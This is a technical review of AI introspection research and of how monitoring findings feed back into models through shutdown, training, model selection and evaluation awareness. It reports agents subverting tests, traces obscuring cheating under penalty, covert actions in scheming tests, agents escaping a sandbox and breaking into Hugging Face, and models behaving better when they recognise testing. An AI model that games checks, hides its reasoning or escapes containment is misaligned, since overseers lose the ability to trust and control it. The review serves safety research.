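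A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but the statement is not grounded if the model has only learned to say it. A grounded self-report would be different if the state it describes were different, which is the condition Lewis set for seeing. Testing for grounding therefore requires changing the state.

Lindsey did this with a technique called concept injection, which Anthropic announced in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*. For each of 50 words, such as "dust" or "poetry", he asked a Claude model to talk about the word and recorded its activations just before it replied. He then subtracted the model's average activations for other words, which left a pattern specific to that word. Next, he told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an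 injected thought and what the thought was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model's response was coherent, reported detecting a thought and identified the injected concept. The model also had to report the detection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise, it might have inferred the injection from its own text, for example after writing about dust for no reason.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the best strength and about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3 per cent. Some variants trained to avoid refusing requests had high false-positive rates. Models not yet trained as assistants did no better than chance overall.

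The injections might have made the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. Random patterns had less effect than concepts. Even when they were injected at a much greater strength, the model reported a detection in only 9 of 100 trials.

Opus 4.1's report was sometimes grounded, but a monitor could not rely on it. Suppose half of all runs contained an injection and the model reported 20 per cent of the injections, with no false alarms. A positive report would prove that there was an injection, but a negative one would lower the probability only from 50 to about 44 per cent. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, then mentioned the ocean, which was the injected concept. Lindsey also stresses that other details in a successful report,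 such as how the thought "felt", may be invented, and that he did not directly show that the fourth condition was met.

Other researchers have repeated the experiment. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald found that large open models could tell that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably say what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". In a follow-up study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates and no false positives. They conclude that the ability comes mostly from the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

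### Information that does not reach the report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reached a more negative result. He altered the activations of eight open models while they worked on standard test questions, then asked whether their computation had changed. He compared the answers with three controls, each for a different way in which a model could seem to introspect without doing so:

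- **Sham runs**, in which he altered nothing. A model that always says yes detects every alteration but also "detects" every sham.
- **Random alterations**, matched in the best case for how much they disrupted the output. A model might notice general damage and not the specific change.
- **A text-only observer**, a second copy of the model that saw only the visible text. Anything it could work out did not require access to the first copy's internal state.

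Even a model that passed all three might not be introspecting. An altered activation could push it directly towards words such as "something felt unusual", without any part of the model registering the alteration. Ferrara calls this first-order leakage, as opposed to second-order access, in which one part of the computation uses another part's state. The alteration could also change how the model processes the question. To rule that out, he sometimes removed the alteration before asking.

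None of the models could tell altered runs from sham runs. In the largest test, with 11,216 pairs of runs on two models, the AUROC was 0.5007. Ferrara treats the excess over 0.5 as meaningless, because counting unreadable answers differently moves the AUROC below 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B reported no change on essentially every run. Mistral 7B reported a change on 95 per cent of altered runs and 90 per cent of sham runs.

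The activations did contain information about whether a run had been altered. A linear probe at the altered layer distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8 per cent accuracy for Qwen and 75 per cent for Mistral. At the deeper layers that Ferrara tested, probes made no errors on 48 test cases. Some of this information also affected Qwen's answers. Qwen always answered no, but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 on altered runs and 0.86 on sham runs, and distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.647.

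This does not contradict Lindsey's result. Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion weights, and his alterations, such as scaling an activation up or down, did not correspond to a concept a model could name. Lindsey's random patterns also worked poorly. Ferrara managed to match the random alterations for disruption in only one model, but this hardly matters because no model passed the simpler comparison with sham runs.

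He concludes that overseers should read activations instead of asking the model, because the signal appears in the activations but not in the report. But the comparison favours the probe, which had learned from labelled examples of the alteration. When Ferrara gave Qwen similar training, it correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs in a test with new patterns. That test used a different kind of alteration, which replaced an activation with a random pattern. Still, the result suggests that the untrained models failed because they had not learned to use the information, much like the model that wrote a wrong answer while its last layer contained the right one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a similar result by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect up to 95.5 per cent of injections and name 71.2 per cent of the concepts, including concepts not used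 in training.

### A trained observer inside the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* applies such training to behaviour that overseers care about. It adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the usual assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can access the activations behind the assistant's answers, but it speaks about the assistant in the third person and is rewarded only for accuracy.

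The researchers trained the observer partly on questions about what the assistant would do next, and checked its answers against several of the assistant's actual responses. For other questions, they instructed the assistant to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the response without seeing the instruction. They later trained the observer to reason about how edits to the input would change the assistant's behaviour. Throughout, they also trained the assistant to keep behaving as it had before.

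These are the average scores on five sets of tests that were not part of the training:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training, applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| External model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation decoder | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
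| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super are larger than Qwen3.6-27B and were trained on the same examples, but they do not share its weights. The researchers take the gap between their scores and the observer's as evidence that access to the assistant's internals helps. The gap probably overstates the benefit, because an external model without this training scored 0.828, well above both. The observer's lead over that model is about 0.08. When the methods reasoned before answering, the lead shrank to 0.001, with the observer at 0.823 and the external model at 0.822. One of the test sets also had only 40 cases.

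The observer is better isolated than an ordinary self-report in one respect, because its questions and answers stay out of the assistant's context and so do not affect what the assistant says next. But the two roles share weights, and training the observer changed the assistant despite an effort to prevent this. The AUROC from asking the assistant directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers could not tell whether the assistant had become better at describing itself or had started to behave in ways that were easier to detect.

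They also leave open whether the observer introspects. It learned only from visible behaviour, so it may have learned to predict the assistant well without reporting on any internal state. Researchers could help settle this with concept injection, by altering one of the assistant's internal states while keeping the conversation fixed and checking whether the observer's answer changes to match.

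## How a monitor's findings act back on the model

A thermometer on a wall does not warm the room. If someone connects it to the radiator, though, its reading at noon affects the temperature at one o'clock, even though the thermometer still gives off no heat of its own. A read-only tap is in the same position once anyone acts on its readings. Let h(t) be the model's internal state at step t, r(t) the monitor's reading of that state, and d(t) what people or software then do about it. The influence runs as follows:

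h(t) → r(t) → d(t) → h(t+1)

A monitor's reading cannot change the state it was taken from, because the model has already computed that state when the monitor copies it. But the decision based on that reading affects the model's next state, so the monitor and the model influence each other over time. The next state can be at the next token, in the next conversation or in the next version of the model.

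People can act on a monitor's readings by stopping the model, training it or choosing a different model. Even when nobody acts, a monitor can influence a model if the model has information about the monitor and behaves differently as a result.

### Blocking and shutdown

A monitor affects a model most quickly when its findings can stop the run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which activation classifiers score every token the model samples and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators use more computation and examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was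 false, so a reading can lead to a pause before anyone has confirmed that it was right.

A monitor's alert can affect training runs other than the one that triggered it. In September 2026, as Diario TI (2026) reported, OpenAI's monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation.

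OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active in July, when its agents escaped from the test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reproduced the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors switched on. The first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Nobody has published an independent check of this reconstruction. It indicates when staff would have received an alert, but not what they would have done or whether the agents would have behaved the same way under monitoring.

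When a blocking monitor raises no alert, it resembles Lewis's idle censor. The model computes what it would have computed without the monitor, apart from small engineering effects such as delays. But the monitor still influences the run, which continues only because the score stayed below the threshold.

### Observation and governance

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues that observing a system is different from governing it. A monitor can detect some violations after they occur, but it can prevent them only if it has the power to block the system's actions. McCann says it then becomes a "governance boundary" and is no longer a monitor. Whichever term is used, blocking actions requires a path back to the model, which observation alone does not.

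McCann also thinks that observation is bound to be incomplete. Suppose a monitor covers 99 per cent of the routes by which an agent can act, and each action independently has a 1 per cent chance of taking a route it does not cover. The probability that at least one of n actions escapes the monitor is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63 per cent after 100 actions and 99.996 per cent after 1,000. But most actions are harmless. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, and harmful actions were no more likely than others to take an uncovered route, the chance of an unobserved harmful action in 1,000 would be only about 0.1 per cent. It would be higher if the agent had learned to prefer those routes.

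His other objection is that a monitor's log can differ from what happened, because the log comes from a separate system that may miss events or rely on outdated information about what it is logging. In the design he prefers, programs cannot act directly. They submit structured requests to a single component, which checks each request and either carries it out or refuses it. Recording its decisions is part of carrying out the actions, so he argues that the record cannot differ from what happened.

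This is a good way to record actions, but McCann's argument does not cover internal states, and extending it to them would end the monitor's isolation from the model. Suppose layer 17 read its input from the monitor's log instead of from the original list of activations. The log would always match what layer 17 used, but any error in the log would alter the model's computation. With a read-only tap, an error in the log misleads the people who read it but does not affect the model. Tamper-proof storage, which OpenAI recommends for agents' transcripts, prevents later edits to a log but cannot restore an event that the software failed to record.

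### How a fixed observer changes the weights

Training on readings takes longer to have an effect than blocking, but the effect lasts because training changes the weights. A fixed, read-only observer can contribute to training even though the calculation networks usually learn from cannot pass back through it. That calculation finds how a small change in each weight would alter an error, and it has to pass back through every component between the weights and the error.

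Reinforcement learning does not need it to. Tong and Yu use a standard formula, the policy gradient, to explain why:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the average reward, τ for a complete run, and R(τ) for that run's reward. At step t the model reads the text sₜ and chooses the token aₜ, to which it gave the probability π(aₜ | sₜ). The symbol ∇ means the direction in which to change the weights to increase a quantity fastest, and E is an average over many runs. For each run, training finds the change in the weights that would have made the run's tokens more likely and multiplies it by the reward.

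The formula uses the reward, R, only as a number, so R can come from a person, a program or a probe. Nobody has to know how R would change if the weights changed slightly.

Take a model with one weight, θ, and two possible answers, A and B. It answers A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is ½ when θ is 0. A fixed probe reads the model's activations and happens to give a score of 1 whenever the answer is A and 0 whenever it is B. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p = ½ for A and −p = −½ for B, so the average is

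½ × 1 × ½ + ½ × 0 × (−½) = ¼.

If training adds this ¼ to the weight, p rises from 0.50 to about 0.56. If the probe had given the opposite scores, the weight would have fallen by ¼ and p to about 0.44. The probe stayed fixed and no gradient passed through it, but the model's weights depend on the probe's scores.

The formula treats the reward as depending only on the text of a run. A probe's score also depends on activations, which can change with the weights even when the text stays the same, so the exact gradient of the average score has a second term that this method omits. The method makes the model more likely to write texts that went with good scores, but it does not directly optimize the activations for a given text. The activations still shift, because the same weights determine both the text and the activations.

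The sum in the formula covers every token in the run, including the reasoning trace. Training that rewards only the final answer therefore also changes how the model writes its traces, but indirectly, unlike a reward for what the trace contains. Korbak and colleagues suggest that traces, like activations, may reveal things that training explicitly discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. A developer who rewards or penalises the trace itself risks losing this advantage.

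### When findings become rewards

OpenAI tested this risk in work published in 2025. Its coding agents had to make a set of software tests pass, and some cheated by subverting the tests. OpenAI reported that a monitor that could read the agent's trace, actions and final output was very successful at flagging the cheating. When the researchers also penalised the agent for what its trace revealed, the trace became less informative, but much of the cheating continued.

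Guan and colleagues later tried simple ways to reduce monitorability by rewarding particular content in the traces, and their evaluations detected the drop. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without that direct pressure, did not materially reduce monitorability in the models they tested. This suggests that indirect pressure has so far been much weaker than direct pressure.

Developers can also create the direct kind by mistake. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that automated graders had seen the reasoning traces in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear drop in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the post and mostly agreed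 with the analysis. In an earlier piece, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood had praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping traces out of training. Evidently, a return path can exist without the developer or informed outsiders knowing about it.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one recommendation is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This removes the most direct way for the trace to affect the reward. The trace could still affect training indirectly, because monitors still read the traces of models in training. If a developer discarded every run that such a monitor flagged, the trace would affect which runs counted towards the average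 in the formula, even if no grader saw it.

### The case for training on readings

Redwood Research argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that finding a flaw is of limited use if nobody tries to remove it. If researchers can detect misalignment, they can study ways to prevent or remove it by checking their results against the detector, or even by training against it. This is more useful when the detector is more robust. OpenAI already trains against unsafe behaviour that its reward models detect, although this differs from rewarding the contents of a trace or an activation.

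Tong and Yu (2026) propose using readings of a model's activations to reward it during training. A reward based only on the final answer gives the model one signal for a long piece of work, while readings from many layers and tokens could indicate where the work went wrong. They have not tested the idea, and they warn that a model may learn internal states that score well without improving its reasoning. They see a greater risk in training the observer alongside the model, since changes in the observer could then improve the readings.

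A monitor's reading loses value as evidence when it is used to train the model. If a model scores well on a probe after being trained on it, the model may have stopped misbehaving or the probe may have stopped detecting the misbehavior, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Tong and Yu suggest that developers first train the observer with the model's weights fixed, then use interventions to test whether its readings reflect something that affects behaviour. They also suggest that developers who then use the readings as rewards compare the observer's scores with task success and with the scores of other observers trained independently. A score that rises while behaviour stays the same is a warning sign. These checks would help, but they depend on other evidence about the model's behaviour, and developers usually want internal readings most when that evidence is poor.

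### Selecting among models

A developer can also use a monitor to decide which model to release. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back. Rejecting a model leaves its weights unchanged but affects which model people use, so the deployed model's internal states depend on what the reviewers found.

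An example with invented figures shows how selection and training interact. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 have a serious flaw. The monitor flags 80 per cent of the flawed models and 5 per cent of the sound ones. Then 20 flawed models and 855 sound ones pass, so 2.3 per cent (20/875) of the passing models are flawed. Now suppose the developer had trained all the candidates on the monitor's readings, and the monitor therefore flagged only 20 per cent of the flawed ones. Then 80 flawed models would pass, and the flawed share would be 8.6 per cent (80/935).

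That comparison assumes that training on the monitor removed no flaws at all, which is unfair to the people who want to do it. If training also reduced the number of flawed candidates, the result could be better or worse:

| Use of the monitor | Flawed candidates | Flawed models it flags | Flawed share of models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 10% | 80% | 2.3% |
| Training and selection, no flaws removed | 10% | 20% | 8.6% |
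| Training and selection, half the flaws removed | 5% | 20% | 4.2% |
| Training and selection, nine in ten flaws removed | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |

With these detection rates, training helps only if it reduces the flawed share of candidates from 10 per cent to below about 2.7 per cent. But the developer would not know how many candidates were flawed or what share of the flawed ones the monitor flagged. The monitor would flag few models after training, whether training had removed the flaws or hidden them. The developer therefore has a strong reason to measure flaws in a way that doesn't depend on the monitor used in training.

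Using a monitor to choose among candidate models puts less pressure on it than training against it does. A verdict of pass or fail provides at most one bit of information per candidate, while reinforcement learning may use a score for each of millions of answers. If the developer rejects a candidate and produces another by the same process, the new one is no more likely than the first to have a flaw that the monitor misses. Changing the process after each rejection until a model passes is riskier, because the final process may produce flaws the monitor misses instead of removing the original flaw.

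### The model's knowledge that it is monitored

A model may learn about a monitor from its instructions or from published descriptions in its training data. This information can affect the model even if the monitor isn't working. If a developer told a model that it was monitored and then secretly switched the monitor off, the model would presumably behave as before. In this case, the monitor affects the model only because people wrote about it.

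Researchers have more evidence about a related kind of knowledge, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests that the company built with Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The tests counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. OpenAI then trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But OpenAI cautioned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, which could account for some of the improvement.

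How much of the fall recognition could explain depends on how often the models recognised the tests. Suppose the trained o3 acted covertly only in tests that it did not recognise. If it recognised half of them, its rate in the other half was 0.8 per cent, which is twice the measured rate but still far below the original model's 13 per cent. For recognition to explain the whole fall, and the training to have had no other effect, the trained model would have had to recognise about 97 per cent of the tests and the original model none.

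In a later post on its alignment blog, OpenAI wrote that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests, citing work on its own o3 and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds for blocking.

A read-only monitor could help detect when a model suspects it is being tested, since a trace or an activation may reveal the suspicion when the model's behaviour doesn't. Training the model until it stopped mentioning tests would be a mistake, because the mentions might disappear while the model still recognised tests. The same problem applies to training against other readings.

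Knowing about a monitor may also affect a model differently from recognising a test. A model in a test might conclude that its actions have no real consequences, while a monitored model in ordinary use could expect both real consequences and someone watching. The results on evaluation awareness therefore do not measure how much monitors change behaviour, but they do point to the danger that a model behaves better when it expects to be observed. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. Monitoring every run would remove the unobserved cases, but a model could still respond to what it believed the monitor could detect.

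### Timing and held-out monitors

One way developers can weaken the return paths and still act on the findings is to delay analysing the readings. If nobody analyses them until a run is over, they cannot affect that run, and if nobody looks at them until training is over, they cannot affect the weights that training produced. They can then influence only later runs or later models.

During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, and it paused access. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company used these failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, before restoring limited access. If OpenAI had kept the findings out of development, they would have remained independent evidence, but the failures would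 not have been fixed. Because OpenAI built the new tests from failures it already knew about, a good result on them is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has yet seen.

Another way is to use one monitor in training and hold another out for checking the result. This works to the extent that the two monitors fail for different reasons. Suppose the held-out monitor also started at 80 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms, and training on the first monitor reduced the held-out one's detection to 60 per cent. If training removed no flaws, 4.5 per cent of the models that passed the held-out monitor would be flawed, which is worse than 2.3 per cent but much better than 8.6. Researchers could estimate the real effect by training a deliberately flawed model against one detection method and measuring how much worse the others became. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and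 text classifiers make different mistakes, which is mildly encouraging, but they did not train the model against either.

A developer also needs to know when a monitor has started to miss things. In the monitoring system OpenAI described in October 2026, activation probes screen much of the activity first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that an AI reviewer also checks a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes clear. If the reviewer found three real problems in that sample, the probes would probably have missed about 60 in all. This check can reveal that the probes have become less reliable, but only if the reviewer can recognise what they missed. Activity from frontier reinforcement learning runs and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes straight to the reviewer.

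Outside assessors could also serve as held-out monitors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations access to its models and systems. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its findings are meant to affect the models. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Its assessments could remain a more independent check, but only as long as OpenAI does not train its models to do well on them.
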